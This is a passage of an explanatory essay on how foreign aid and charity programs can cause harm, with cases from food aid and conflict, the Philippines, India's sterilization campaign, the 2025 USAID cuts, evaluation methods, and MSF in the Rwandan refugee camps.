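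Christian and Barrett acknowledge that one irrelevant variable proves little, because anyone who tries enough of them will find one that fits. So they also generated 1,000 artificial series, each wandering randomly from year to year, and used them in place of the real harvests. Estimates from a meaningless instrument should scatter around zero, but these were positive on average.

This happens because wars attract food aid, so a fake series that happens to rise and fall with war will also tend to rise and fall with aid. The series then appears to increase both, and dividing one increase by the other gives a positive number. If the series happens to fall when war rises, it appears to reduce both, and dividing one negative number by another also gives a positive number. The method therefore tends to show that food aid increases war, whether or not it does.

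Nunn and Qian's full version guards against this by comparing countries that regularly got American food with countries that rarely did, which removes any trend the two groups share. Christian and Barrett reply that the comparison doesn't remove a trend that was stronger in one group. If conflict rose and fell more steeply in the regular recipients, for whatever reason, the false result would come back.

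The dispute is still open. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict*, lists a 2016 paper by Chu and colleagues that reproduced the original result and judged it robust. But reanalysing the same harvests in the same years can't rule out that the result was a coincidence. *The Economic Journal* published Christian and Barrett's critique in 2024. Koppenberg, Mishra and Hirsch reviewed the whole literature in *Food Aid and Violent Conflict* (2023) and concluded that no study has a compelling design, including a 2020 study that found food aid makes conflicts rarer and shorter.

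USAID, the American aid agency, also objected to using whole countries and whole years as the unit of analysis. The agency had an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable, since national totals don't show whether the wheat went to places near the fighting.

Food aid has probably lengthened some wars. We don't know its average effect, or even whether that effect is harmful.

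### Development projects and insurgent attacks

Evidence from inside a single country is better. In 2003 the Philippine government started KALAHI-CIDSS, a program that gave villages money for small public works that they chose. The World Bank paid part of the cost. By 2009 the program had operated in 4,000 villages in 184 municipalities, including some in areas where insurgents were fighting the government.

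A poverty threshold decided which municipalities could take part. Crost, Felter and Johnston (2014), in *Aid under Fire*, compared municipalities just poor enough to qualify with others that narrowly missed out. Places on either side of an arbitrary line should be much alike except that one group gets the program, so this comes close to drawing lots. (Economists call it a regression discontinuity design.)

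Municipalities that barely qualified for the program had a large increase in conflict casualties compared with those that just missed qualifying. Most of the increase came from attacks that insurgents started, and these were concentrated in the early stages of preparation. There would have been little to loot that early, which makes looting a less likely motive. Crost and colleagues think the insurgents wanted to sabotage the program because its success would increase support for the government.

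This design is much more credible than the one based on wheat harvests, but its results apply only to municipalities near the threshold, and the poorest ones may have reacted differently. Insurgents may also have moved attacks from ineligible municipalities to eligible ones next door. Moving ten attacks would widen the gap between two neighboring municipalities by twenty without changing the total. The program would still have made people in the eligible municipality worse off, but their neighbors would be safer.

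The finding also doesn't extend to every kind of aid. An earlier study of Iraq associated development projects with less violence, though it had no such threshold to use. Crost and his colleagues later found some evidence that cash transfers in the Philippines reduced violence, possibly because money paid directly to families gives insurgents no project to attack. Joseph Felter, one of the three, told his Stanford research center, CISAC, that donors should plan for such reactions from insurgents rather than stop delivering aid.

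### Population programs and India's forced sterilizations

Foundations can also do harm through the ideas they pay for. In 1952 John D. Rockefeller III founded the Population Council, a research organization concerned with rapid population growth. Over the next two decades, the Council and the Ford and Rockefeller foundations trained demographers, financed university centers and contraceptive research, and advised governments. They turned population control into an international profession with its own experts and journals.

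In 1952, India adopted the world's first official policy of limiting population. Both foundations offered support, according to *Global Population Control*, an article in the Catholic opinion magazine New Oxford Review. The Rockefeller Foundation also backed the first large field test of family planning, in the Indian district of Khanna. According to History News Network's *Matthew Connelly*, researchers visited 8,000 villagers every month, gave them contraceptives and monitored a second group that got none. After five years, the women given contraceptives had the higher birth rate. This suggested that villagers might not want what the experts were offering, but the programs grew anyway.

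In the 1960s India's government began setting numerical targets for its officials and paying people who accepted sterilization or an intrauterine device. Foreign donors encouraged this. President Lyndon Johnson released food aid to drought-stricken India in small batches while he waited for progress on birth control and farming. In 1972 the World Bank began lending India money for population work.

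In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, pushed for mass sterilization, and officials with quotas to fill withheld salaries, licenses and housing from people who couldn't produce a sterilization certificate. In some places the police rounded men up. Doctors performed more than 8 million sterilizations in the year to March 1977, about three times as many as the year before. Nobody knows what share of them were forced. A government inquiry later recorded more than 1,700 deaths linked to the operations.

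In *Fatal Misconception* (2008), the historian Matthew Connelly holds the funders partly responsible. He argues that they built a movement that thought it knew poor people's interests better than poor people did. In his account, the movement taught governments to treat births as a number to bring down, pressed India for results, and kept up its support when the methods became brutal. World Bank president Robert McNamara visited India in 1976, at the height of the campaign, and praised the government's resolve. Connelly doesn't claim that the funders ordered the campaign, and his account gives Sanjay Gandhi a crucial role, as The New York Sun's *Birth Control* makes clear.

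The Christian Science Monitor's *Family planning gone awry* calls Connelly's book fairly balanced. It notes that he is the youngest of eight children in a Catholic family and openly supports reproductive rights.

Much can be said in the funders' defense. Indian politicians and doctors had wanted birth control before the American money arrived, and a planning committee of the Congress party endorsed it in the late 1930s. The ideas and the money had been in India for more than twenty years before force was used on this scale, and that happened only after the government had jailed its opponents and censored the press. South Korea and Taiwan also took the Population Council's advice, and neither had a comparable campaign. The funders also disagreed among themselves. A Times Higher Education review, *Fatal Misconception* (2008), describes such movements as shifting alliances of uneasy factions,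 which makes it hard to blame one member for what another did. Many women also wanted contraceptives and were glad to get them.

Rockefeller himself had changed his mind by then. At the United Nations population conference in Bucharest in 1974, ten months before the emergency began, he called for a reappraisal of the whole approach, with more attention to economic development and the position of women. This reflects well on him, but it also shows that a founder may have little control over a field once it has its own experts, targets and government departments.

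Connelly's case is strongest on what the funders knew, encouraged and failed to condemn, because letters and minutes record those things. It is weaker on what would have happened without the funders. A trial can compare many villages, but India's emergency happened only once, with no comparison case. Indian leaders could well have adopted targets and incentives on their own, perhaps some years later. The funders seem to have made the campaign easier to carry out and justify, though the size of their effect probably can't be quantified.

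### The American aid cuts of 2025

Early in 2025 the Trump administration began to dismantle USAID, which had provided over 40% of the world's humanitarian funding, according to Fortune (2025). It cut 83% of the agency's programs. The administration argued that USAID had misspent billions and achieved little since the end of the Cold War, the public radio station WHYY reported.

That summer *The Lancet* published an estimate that the cuts could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. CIDRAP's *USAID defunding could lead to 14 million deaths worldwide from infectious diseases* outlines the method. The researchers first compared death rates at different levels of USAID support across 133 countries and territories from 2001 to 2021, adjusting for population, economic conditions and health care. From this they estimated that the agency's money had prevented about 92 million deaths.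 They then simulated the years to 2030 twice, once with funding at its 2023 level and once with the 83% cut. The 14 million is the difference between the two simulations, according to UCLA, where one of the researchers works, and it includes over 4.5 million deaths of children under five.

Ninety-two million deaths prevented over 21 years is about 4.4 million a year. About 55 million people died worldwide in a typical year of that period, so the estimate implies that the toll would have been about 8% higher without USAID. That is possible, but it is a large effect for one agency.

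The estimate could be too high because USAID did not allocate its money at random. Countries that received a lot of it often had other large donors as well, or governments that were already improving their clinics. Statistical adjustments only account for differences that researchers can measure, and this study had no equivalent of the Philippine poverty threshold to help account for the others. Other donors or the countries' own governments may have saved some of the lives that the study attributes to USAID.

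There is little doubt, however, that the cuts will kill people. Randomized trials have shown that malaria nets and HIV drugs save lives, and people with HIV who stop taking their drugs become ill again. USAID paid for both the nets and the drugs on a huge scale. The death toll could be 14 million or a fraction of that number, which could still be in the millions.

The Spanish government and the Rockefeller Foundation funded a follow-up study, published in *The Lancet Global Health* in February 2026, according to Madison365. It covered cuts by all donors, since others had followed the United States in reducing aid. CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* puts the expected fall in aid between 2023 and 2026 at 56% for the United States, 39% for Britain, 36% for Germany and 19% for France.

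| Study | Cuts modeled | Countries in the data | Additional deaths by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 83% of USAID programs | 133 | Over 14 million |
| 2026, severe scenario | Severe cuts by all donors | 93 | 22.6 million |
| 2026, milder scenario | Recent downward trend continues, all donors | 93 | 9.4 million |

The total fell from 14 million to 9.4 million because the two studies covered different countries and made different assumptions about future funding. Devex, a news service for the aid industry, described the newer results as a slightly better picture, but they don't show that fewer people have died than the researchers feared. *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths* (Collins, 2026) describes how the second study took its link between aid and deaths from the years 2002 to 2021, so it includes no deaths from after the cuts.

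So the later data in these studies are about money. Counting the deaths will take longer, because many of the poorest countries don't register most deaths. Their child mortality figures come largely from surveys that ask mothers about births and deaths over the previous several years. Researchers will then have to separate the effect of the cuts from the effects of wars, droughts and epidemics in the same years.

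The forecasts of 14 million and 9.4 million deaths compare the cuts with continued funding, so they measure the harm done by the decision to cut. As with the mentoring charity's exit, the aid itself did harm only where it had displaced another source of help, for example where a health ministry never set up its own supply of HIV drugs because the Americans already had one. Neither forecast separates the deaths caused by this displacement from the rest.

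### Telling strong evidence from a plausible story

Christian and Barrett cite a review that found 9,413 studies on development aid and violence, only 19 of which had a plausible way of separating cause from coincidence. Almost any finding from the others would have a reasonable explanation, because aid could plausibly increase or reduce violence. For example, food aid can feed rebels, but it can also feed hungry people who might otherwise join them.

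The evidence is stronger when something unrelated to the outcome decides who gets aid, and does so in many separate cases. The Philippine trial assigned each village separately, and the poverty threshold had many municipalities on either side of it. But all the regular recipients of American wheat shared a single series of harvests, so one coincidence could skew the whole result, and adding more countries wouldn't have helped much.

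A good explanation should also make predictions that could turn out wrong. If extra demand was the problem in the Philippines, eggs should have become more expensive while rice did not. If the insurgents were saboteurs rather than thieves, they should have attacked early. Both predictions held, although the one about eggs held only in some villages. An equally useful test is to run the same analysis on something that can't possibly matter, as Christian and Barrett did with cassettes, and see whether it also appears to have an effect.

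Some harm can be established without statistics. A man whom the police took to a sterilization camp would not otherwise have had the operation, so his own testimony is enough. But children are stunted, wars continue and people die of malaria with or without aid, so only a comparison can show what the aid added. Showing what the foundations added to the sterilizations also requires a comparison, and nobody has found a good one.

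## Why do evaluations miss harm, and what methods find it?

Filmer and colleagues found the extra stunting in the Philippines because they measured children whose families received nothing. Few aid evaluators measure effects on people outside the program. Most don't seriously consider unintended effects of any kind, although they are supposed to under the OECD criteria.

### How often evaluators look

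USAID funded an early count, *Meta-Evaluation of Quality and Coverage of USAID Evaluations 2009-2012*, in which Hageboeck, Frumkin and Monschein (2013) graded 340 evaluations on several dozen points, including whether they dealt with unplanned results. About 15% did, according to Radboud University's *The Unintended Effects of International Cooperation*. The graders noted that this point may not apply to every evaluation, but an evaluator can hardly know whether it applies without looking for unplanned results.

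The Dutch search described in *Assessing International Development Cooperation* was broader. The researchers downloaded 1,071 documents from government websites and an archive. After removing duplicates, anything from before 2000, anything not in Dutch or English, and 90 sets of instructions to evaluators, they had 644 evaluations. They used software to search these for pairs of words, one from a list that included "unintended", "perverse" and "boomerang", and one from a list that included "effect", "outcome" and "incentive". The software also searched for a few standalone terms, such as "side-effect". The researchers then checked the matches by hand. The one in six evaluations that carefully considered unintended effects identified 177 different ones.

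A word search can miss harm that evaluators describe in other terms. The Dutch word list included "harmful" and "negative", but the English one had neither, so the search could have missed an English report of a project's "negative impact" on farmers. The true share may therefore be somewhat higher than one in six.

The 90 sets of instructions help explain why it is so low. Thirty contained none of the search terms, and 29 used them only in an irrelevant sense. Another 27 asked about unintended effects in general terms, and only four named specific effects to look for. One of these four, for an evaluation of Dutch embassies' grants to local charities, warned that such grants had drawn charities' attention away from the people they served and towards their donors.

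Norway's aid agency, Norad, commissioned a similar study, *Unintended Effects in Evaluations of Norwegian Aid* (2014), for which two researchers read 78 reports. They found "unintended" or a similar word in 36 of them (46%), but a single use was enough to count, and they judged most of the discussion shallow. Fewer than 40% of the instructions given to evaluators mentioned unintended effects, although the figure in the study's preface is almost half. About one in three evaluators who had been asked to discuss such effects ignored the request.

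In the most recent count, *Progress and pitfalls when evaluating the unintended effects of public policy*, Rana, Koch and Diem (2025) reviewed 254 German evaluations and found more attention to unintended effects than in the Dutch, Norwegian or American evaluations. But German evaluators applied the label too freely, favored positive effects and overlooked some types altogether. An evaluator can satisfy the OECD's requirement by reporting an unexpected benefit, so a rising count of unintended effects doesn't necessarily mean that evaluators are finding more harm.

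### Why they miss it

Evaluators usually start with a list of questions based on the program's goals. In Bangladesh, new wells reduced deaths from diarrhea by giving people an alternative to polluted surface water. An evaluation that measured only diarrhea would have rated the wells a success. But the groundwater contained arsenic, and Stratil (2024) gives an estimate of 40 million people exposed to harmful concentrations.

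Public health researchers make the same mistake. In 2014, researchers in the field checked 43 evaluation plans that Britain's main funder of such studies had supported since 2010. Fourteen plans didn't mention harm, 17 covered only the risk that the program might worsen what it was meant to improve, and 12 also covered other harms. Only one included a plan to study how harm might come about.

Many evaluators also sample only participants, so they can't detect harm to anyone else. They can even miss harm to people who used to live on the project site. If a plantation project pushes families off their land, a later survey of the area will include the people who replaced them but not the families who left.

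Follow-up often ends too soon to detect harm. An evaluation of Tennessee's pre-kindergarten program that stopped after the first year would have reported a success. Green (2021), in *The Top 10 unintended effects of international cooperation*, describes people who have always protected a forest and then receive two years of payments for doing so. When the payments stop, they may no longer want to protect it for free, but an evaluator who visited during the second year would find the forest intact.

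Much of the data comes from the organization that runs the program. Funders usually require project managers to report only on planned results, and those managers have an interest in reporting good news. Even simple measures can mislead. GiveWell, for example, learned that chlorine use in a water program had been over-reported. The people evaluators interview may also be afraid of losing their funding. According to Norad, some talk frankly but expect the evaluator to leave what they say out of the report.

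An average can hide harm to a subgroup, and evaluators often fail to break their results down. Hageboeck and colleagues found that only 20% of the 274 evaluations that should have separated results for men and women throughout did so. However, testing many subgroups can produce false findings of harm. If a program has no effect on anyone and an evaluator tests 20 separate subgroups, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show statistically significant harm. Evaluators should therefore choose a few subgroups in advance, based on who is most likely to be hurt.

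Evaluators are also short of time and money. Of 24 team leaders who answered a survey question about recent USAID evaluations, only nine said they had enough time to analyze their data, and four said they had virtually none. The two researchers who worked for Norad, both evaluators themselves, add that a controversial finding needs stronger proof and leads to long arguments with the funder and the organization under review. Evaluation budgets rarely cover those arguments, so writing something vague is cheaper.

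This may be why small problems get more attention than large ones. One team of evaluators visiting refugee camps in Somalia learned that "gatekeepers", who resembled a local mafia, controlled the camps and took advantage of the aid. The evaluators mentioned this but didn't examine it in detail or ask whether the aid was strengthening crime outside the camps. They wrote more about practical matters such as housing design.

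People who believe in aid may also fear that evidence of harm will discredit all of it. The Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, studied the side effects of humanitarian aid in South Sudan, where aid had reached 5.1 million people in 2016. The researchers concluded that the aid was giving the government income and legitimacy. They wanted more of it to come directly from neighboring countries instead of through the capital, but didn't propose ending it. According to Koch's *Foreign Aid and Its Unintended Consequences*, aid agencies were furious and sent so many comments that the full report never came out. Similar pressures may help explain the missing studies in crime prevention.

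Their fear has some basis. Dirk-Jan Koch, a professor who also works for the Dutch foreign ministry, investigated claims that rules on "conflict minerals" had terrible side effects. He found that people who stood to gain from deregulation had exaggerated those effects. But the best way to answer an exaggerated claim is with an evaluation that measures harm properly.

### Ten effects to look for

Evaluators often say they don't know which unintended effects to look for. The researchers behind the Dutch search tried to solve this with a list of ten types. To qualify, a type had to appear in at least three articles by different groups of authors, and in at least three areas of aid and three parts of the world. Koch has since revised the list:

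| Effect | What happens | Times found in Dutch evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backlash | Local leaders turn against a cause because foreigners support it | 0 |
| Conflict | Aid strengthens armed groups or creates tension between communities | 2 |
| Migration and resettlement | People move towards a project, or have to make way for it | 5 |
| Price | Food, rent or other goods become more expensive or cheaper | 8 |
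| Marginalization | Vulnerable people fall further behind | 11 |
| Behavioral | People respond in ways the planners didn't expect | 16 |
| Negative spillover | A problem moves elsewhere, as when a charity hires away government staff | 19 |
| Governance | Aid changes how well a government works, for better or worse | 20 |
| Environmental | Economic progress damages nature or the climate | Not on the original list |
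| Ripple | Benefits spread beyond the people the program served | 55 |

The original list had "poor-process" effects where this one has environmental effects. The Dutch evaluations contained 35 cases of poor-process effects, such as several donors training the same people because nobody coordinated.

The counts show what evaluators noticed, which may be very different from what happened. Evaluators recorded ripple effects far more often than any other type, and these are the only type that is good by definition. Koch (2021), in *A blind-spot mirror for evaluators*, found it striking that evaluators recorded no backlash, because academics write about it often. In one example of backlash, some local leaders in Afghanistan gained support by dismissing women's rights as foreign interference.

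The list was made for aid and needs additions for other programs. For example, it has no entry for deviancy training, though that could come under behavioral effects. It also doesn't show how a particular program might cause each type of harm.

### Dark logic models

Planners often draw a logic model, a diagram of how a program's money and staff are supposed to lead, through its activities, to results. A dark logic model is a second diagram of how the same program could hurt people. British public health researchers proposed the idea after one of them led the evaluation of a program that seemed to backfire badly.

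That program, the Young People's Development Programme, gave English teenagers aged 13 to 15 extra lessons, sports, arts and mentoring. It was meant to reduce teenage pregnancy, drug use and exclusion from school. The evaluators compared 1,637 participants at 27 sites with 1,087 similar teenagers at 27 other sites. Girls in the program had nearly four times as many pregnancies as girls in the comparison group, and more than twice as many participants played truant. The sites weren't randomly assigned and many teenagers dropped out of the study, so the true effect could have been much smaller. Still, the evaluators concluded that the program was at best ineffective and probably harmful.

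They hadn't expected this, so they had collected no numerical data that could test why it happened. If they had built a dark logic model, they would have written down possible reasons at the start. They suggest building one in four steps.

The evaluator begins with an ordinary logic model, which sets out how the program is supposed to work. Researchers working for Norad found that many evaluations never set this out, which made it hard to tell intended effects from unintended ones.

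Next, the evaluator considers how staff and participants might respond to the program's rules. The government had given the English sites targets for recruiting and keeping teenagers, and paid less attention to whether the sites delivered the program as designed. Some sites met their targets by taking students whose schools required them to attend the program instead of class. Those students missed lessons and may have come to see themselves as delinquents.

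The third step is to compare the program with similar ones, preferably some that worked and some that did harm. An American program that had reduced teenage pregnancy didn't select individual teenagers for their risky behavior, whereas the English program did. Some harmful programs had also brought high-risk teenagers together.

Finally, the evaluator talks to people who know the places and organizations involved. Managers at the English sites might have explained that their staff were anxious about the recruitment targets and that many saw the program mainly as a way to fund work they were already doing.

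The result is a short list of plausible harms and the data needed to detect each one. Evaluators won't anticipate every harm, so they still need open-ended interviews.

### Ignoring the goals and asking the neighbors

Michael Scriven, a philosopher who helped establish evaluation as a discipline, proposed a different solution in the early 1970s, called goal-free evaluation. The evaluator doesn't know what the program is trying to achieve. A go-between handles contact with the managers and removes the goals from any documents. The evaluator watches the program, talks to the people it affects, works out what has changed for them and compares those changes with what they need. Somebody else can compare the findings with the official goals later.

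An evaluator who doesn't know that the Bangladeshi wells were supposed to prevent diarrhea has no reason to concentrate on diarrhea. But people can often guess a program's goals from its activities, and an evaluator without official goals may substitute personal ones. The evaluator also has no limit on what to measure. A funder that wants to know whether the program achieved its goals still needs an ordinary evaluation.

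Surveying people outside the program is more straightforward, but the evaluator has to choose the right comparison group. Suppose a cash program has no effect on stunting among recipients' children but raises it among their neighbors' children by 11 percentage points. If the evaluator uses the neighbors as the control group, the program will appear to have reduced stunting among recipients' children by 11 points.

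The Philippine trial avoided this mistake by comparing the neighbors with similar families in other villages. Evaluators elsewhere can do the same by deciding who might lose out, such as families who buy food in the same market or workers who want the same jobs, and surveying those people in places with and without the program. Varying the share of people who receive help is even better, because any harm to their neighbors should increase with that share.

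Evaluations also need to include people who move. Koch recommends tracing those who left, interviewing new arrivals, and returning several years after the program ends.

### What medicine does

When researchers test a new drug, they record adverse events, meaning any medical problem a patient has during the trial, whether or not the drug seems to have caused it. A doctor looking at a single heart attack can't tell whether the drug caused it, but the full record shows whether heart attacks are more common on the drug than on a placebo.

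CONSORT, the standard medical journals use for reporting randomized trials, has one item on harm. A longer harms checklist followed in 2004, but researchers didn't use it consistently. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and Golder, 2023) replaces that checklist, changing 13 items and adding three. Readers need to know how researchers looked for harm as well as what they found, because "no harms reported" could mean that they asked every patient and found nothing, or that they never asked.

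Large trials often have an independent monitoring board too, whose members see each group's results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. They normally agree on stopping rules in advance, because repeated checking produces false alarms. If a board tests a drug that has no effect five times at the usual 5% threshold, it has about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference at least once.

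The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why such boards matter. In the 1980s, American doctors commonly gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In 1989, on the board's advice, the investigators stopped giving patients two of the drugs. By the final count, 63 of 755 patients taking those drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, so they would have seemed successful in a trial that measured only that.

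### A worked example

The charity that mentors teenagers with one conviction could use several of these methods together. Its ordinary logic model is simple: a teenager meets a mentor every week, learns to trust them, spends less time with friends who break the law and goes to school more often. As a result, the teenager commits fewer crimes. For the dark version, the evaluator considers how each of these steps could go wrong. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a real charity would have to choose its own:

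| How mentoring could do harm | What to measure | When to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group outings introduce teenagers to others who reward bad behavior | Share who have made a friend with a criminal record since joining, in both groups | Stop the outings if the share is 10 points higher among mentored teenagers |
| Mentors quit and teenagers feel rejected | Share of mentors who leave within six months | Stop assigning new mentors if it exceeds 20% |
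| Meetings take the place of lessons | Days of school missed, in both groups | Move the meetings if mentored teenagers miss five more days a year |
| The city cuts its own youth service because the charity has arrived | Places available in other services | Stop expanding until the city restores them |
| Any of these, or something nobody thought of | Reoffending within two years, in both groups | Stop the program if 17 more mentored teenagers than controls reoffend |

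The last threshold assumes that the charity starts with 500 teenagers, assigns mentors to 250 of them by lottery, and waits to take on another group until the evaluator has followed everyone for two years. Without mentoring, about 30% should reoffend, or 75 of the 250 controls. If mentoring has no effect, the mentored group will still have at least 17 more reoffenders than the control group about five times in 100, by chance. If mentoring raises reoffending to 38%, the rule will stop the program a little over 60 times in 100.

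A stricter threshold of 32 would cause a false alarm only about once in 1,000 trials, but it would catch the same harm only about one time in seven. Medical boards often demand very strong evidence that a drug works before they stop a trial for that reason. Accepting weaker evidence of harm makes sense here, because a false alarm would end a program that nobody has shown to be useful.

Suppose mentoring raises reoffending by eight percentage points and the charity planned to mentor 250 more teenagers. Stopping would prevent about 20 of them from reoffending. But if mentoring helps, the two-year wait leaves all 250 without it. The earlier measures in the table reduce this problem because the charity can correct a bad outing or a school timetable within months.

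An independent board should see the figures, and the charity should agree to the thresholds in writing before anyone has results. Otherwise the charity may end the evaluation and keep the program, as California did with its prison visits.

The evaluator should ask teenagers about their offending instead of relying only on arrests. If the police know who is in the program and watch them more closely, arrests could rise even if the teenagers commit no more crimes than before.

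### Do these methods work, and what do they cost?

The methods with the best evidence are measuring outcomes that aren't a program's goals and surveying non-participants. Researchers found the deaths in the heart trial and the stunting in the Philippines with these methods, and would probably have missed both otherwise.

Dark logic models have much weaker support. Their inventors applied the method to the English youth program after they knew the results, when it was much easier to think of explanations. A fair test would ask people to write models for many programs before the trial results are known, then count how many real harms they predicted and how many false ones. No such test seems to exist. Few people have used goal-free evaluation, so there is little evidence about it either.

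Asking evaluators to look for specific effects sometimes helps them find harm. In one evaluation of the Norwegian Refugee Council, the evaluators were instructed to check whether food vouchers had side effects. The funder suspected that people in Somalia were selling the vouchers on the street, but the evaluators found no sign of this. The instruction still seems to have prompted them to look for other problems. In Pakistan, they learned that refugees had built walls inside their one-room houses to separate men from women, which cut the women off from the only window, and the Council changed the design.

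Another set of instructions, for an evaluation of Norway's cultural and sports exchanges, mentioned a suspicion that local leaders were demanding sex in return for trips to Norway. The evaluators didn't discuss it.

A dark logic model may take only a few days of meetings, but collecting the data can be expensive. Surveying as many non-participants as participants roughly doubles the number of interviews. A subgroup that makes up a quarter of the sample has about twice the margin of error of the whole, so measuring it as precisely would take four times as many people from that subgroup. Evaluators may also have to warn participants about the harms they are looking for, which could lead people to report problems they had kept quiet about, or to exaggerate.

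Koch argues that catching problems early saves money and that evaluators can find most unintended effects for free by listening to people. Listening may have been enough to learn about the walls in Pakistan, which any of the women could have described, but only a comparison between villages could reveal the stunting.

Koch is more convincing about how funders treat the cost of checking for harm. The European Union lets charities spend 7% of a grant on overhead, wherever they work. Koch sits on the board of an organization that turned down an EU contract for peacebuilding in Somalia because the 7% wouldn't cover its checks for possible harm. By his account, a less experienced charity that took those risks less seriously accepted the contract.

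## What does "do no harm" require of an aid agency?

The organization that turned down the EU contract in Somalia was following a norm that aid agencies call "do no harm". The phrase comes from medicine. The words don't appear in the Hippocratic Oath (Di Giovanni, *A Pebble in the Shoe*), although many people think they do. *From Principle to Practice* (Wallace, 2015) traces the idea to *Epidemics*, another ancient Greek text associated with Hippocrates, which tells physicians to help, or at least to do no harm.

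Aid workers took up the phrase "do no harm" in the early 1990s, when looters were living off food aid in Somalia. In 1993 a group of donors, UN agencies and charities began a joint study of how aid affects wars, and the American economist Mary Anderson led it. A year later, the same problem appeared in an extreme form in the refugee camps on Rwanda's borders.

### The Rwandan refugee camps

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organized the murder of 800,000 to one million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A mainly Tutsi rebel army then drove the extremists from power, and hundreds of thousands of Hutu fled to Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), Tanzania and Burundi. Some left because they feared reprisals, and others because officials who had taken part in the genocide persuaded or forced them to go.

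In *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995*, Binet (2026) reconstructs what the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) knew about those officials. On April 29, 170,000 people crossed into Tanzania and settled at Benaco. MSF's staff had seen severe malnutrition among Burundian refugees the year before, when food deliveries broke down, so they concentrated on food, water and vaccines. Agencies organized the camp along the same administrative lines as Rwanda, which left the old mayors in charge. One MSF administrator noticed how orderly the camp was but didn't understand why, and shook hands with a mayor who was a notorious killer.

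By June the signs were obvious. Tutsi survivors had accused some of the mayors of organizing massacres, and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, was paying mayors $24 a month as assistants. Its spokesperson said the mayors were innocent until proven guilty. The leaders also drew up the food distribution lists, and MSF could tell from its own vaccination lists that they were claiming food for far too many people.

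In Zaire, the defeated army had kept some of its heavy weapons. In early August a UNHCR official estimated that soldiers were taking 40 to 60% of the aid meant for 100,000 refugees at the Mugunga camp. A French doctor working there also described soldiers driving off with entire truckloads of food. A few days later Alain Destexhe, MSF's international secretary-general, warned in a newspaper article that aid, while saving thousands of lives, was helping the defeated army prepare for another war.

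Some of the killers had jobs in the camps. Hilsum's *Rwanda* describes a meeting with Pauline Nyiramasuhuko, a former government minister who was working in a camp in Zaire, tracing the families of lost children. An international tribunal later convicted her of genocide.

So the agencies knew about the problem by August, but they had good reason not to stop work at once. Cholera and dysentery were killing refugees. In a survey of Zaire's Katale camp, MSF found that 8.3% of the people had died within 20 days. If the rate was similar in the other camps around the city of Goma, about 80,000 of the million refugees there had died.

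Sending everyone home wasn't a safe alternative either. Agencies had heard that the new government's soldiers were abusing people who returned, and the camp leaders spread rumors that anyone who wanted to leave was an enemy agent. UNHCR cancelled a convoy of 144 refugees in August because of threats against them. In November, charities in Zaire asked the UN Security Council for an international police force to separate the killers from the other refugees, but the appeal failed.

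MSF is a federation of national sections, and they disagreed about what to do next. The French section left Zaire in November and Tanzania in December. It said that the medical emergency was over and that it would not strengthen the people responsible for the genocide or make them look legitimate. The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed because refugees still needed care and because the sections thought they could still weaken the leaders' control. The Belgians tried to keep aid out of the leaders' hands, and the Dutch collected evidence to use in lobbying governments.

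The Moscow Times' *Charity Quits Camps* reported instead that MSF's French section left Tanzania because the refugees were eating better than the local population. Fiona Terry, who ran the section's work there, put malnutrition at 2 to 4% among the refugees and about 7% among Tanzanians. The two explanations are compatible, because the healthier the refugees were, the less good MSF was doing to outweigh the harm.

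In July 1995 the Belgian and Dutch sections decided to leave too, since nothing had improved. Their strategy had failed to break the leaders' control, but this doesn't prove the French were right to leave earlier, because the sections that stayed treated patients for another year. The French could also leave with less harm to the refugees because other agencies remained. If every agency had left, the refugees would probably have gone hungry before the soldiers, who had guns.

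### Anderson's framework

In *Do No Harm*, Anderson (1999) argued that aid given during a war becomes part of the war, even if the agency tries to stay neutral. She thought agencies could predict much of the damage their aid would do and redesign their projects to avoid it, and her framework is a procedure for doing this.

Staff first decide which conflict matters, since most disagreements never become violent. They then list the "dividers", or sources of tension, such as competition for land or memories of a massacre. They also list the "connectors", or things that people on both sides share, such as a market, a language or an irrigation system. Wallace, who worked on the project with Anderson, says outsiders often miss the connectors because violence attracts more attention than ordinary life.

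Next, staff break the project down into its choices: what to provide, who gets it, whom to hire, which local partners and officials to work with, and how to deliver it. For each choice, they ask how the resources could make a divider or connector stronger or weaker. Wallace describes five ways this can happen:

- One side gets more of the aid than the other.
- The aid gives a leader legitimacy, as UNHCR's wages may have done for the Rwandan mayors.
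- Prices, wages or profits change, so some people gain from the war economy and others lose.
- Aid pays for food or health care that the authorities would otherwise have provided, leaving them more money for fighting.
- Somebody steals it.

According to Wallace, thieves need to know about the goods, find them valuable, have an opportunity to take them and expect to get away with it. An agency that can't punish thieves may still be able to prevent theft by delivering food at unannounced times or choosing a grain that sells for less. This would have been difficult at Mugunga, because soldiers oversaw the distribution themselves.

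Staff also consider the messages their behavior sends. If an agency evacuates its foreign staff and leaves local staff behind, people will conclude that it values some lives more than others. If it hires gunmen to guard its trucks, it accepts that whoever has weapons decides who gets food. These effects are much harder to trace than stolen grain, and the claim that they influence a war is more speculative.

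Finally, staff members list alternatives to any choice that seems harmful, check whether each alternative would cause new problems, and change the project. They repeat the analysis as conditions change.

### Rebuilding houses in Tajikistan

CDA's *Do No Harm Workshop* (2017), a training manual from the organization behind Anderson's project, applies the framework to a Save the Children program in Tajikistan's Khatlon province, run after fighting there in the early 1990s between two groups, the Garmi and the Kulyabi. The war had destroyed mainly Garmi houses, and Kulyabi families had moved into some of the Garmi houses still standing. About three-quarters of the villages were home to only one group.

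The groups also had many connectors. They shared a language and a religion, had intermarried and had worked together in state enterprises. Committees of elders were already settling disputes over houses.

Save the Children wanted refugees to return, as a first step towards reconciliation. It surveyed the damage and gave villagers food in return for rebuilding the houses. The program did very well by its own measures, rebuilding 60% of the province's destroyed homes and meeting the food needs of more than 60,000 people.

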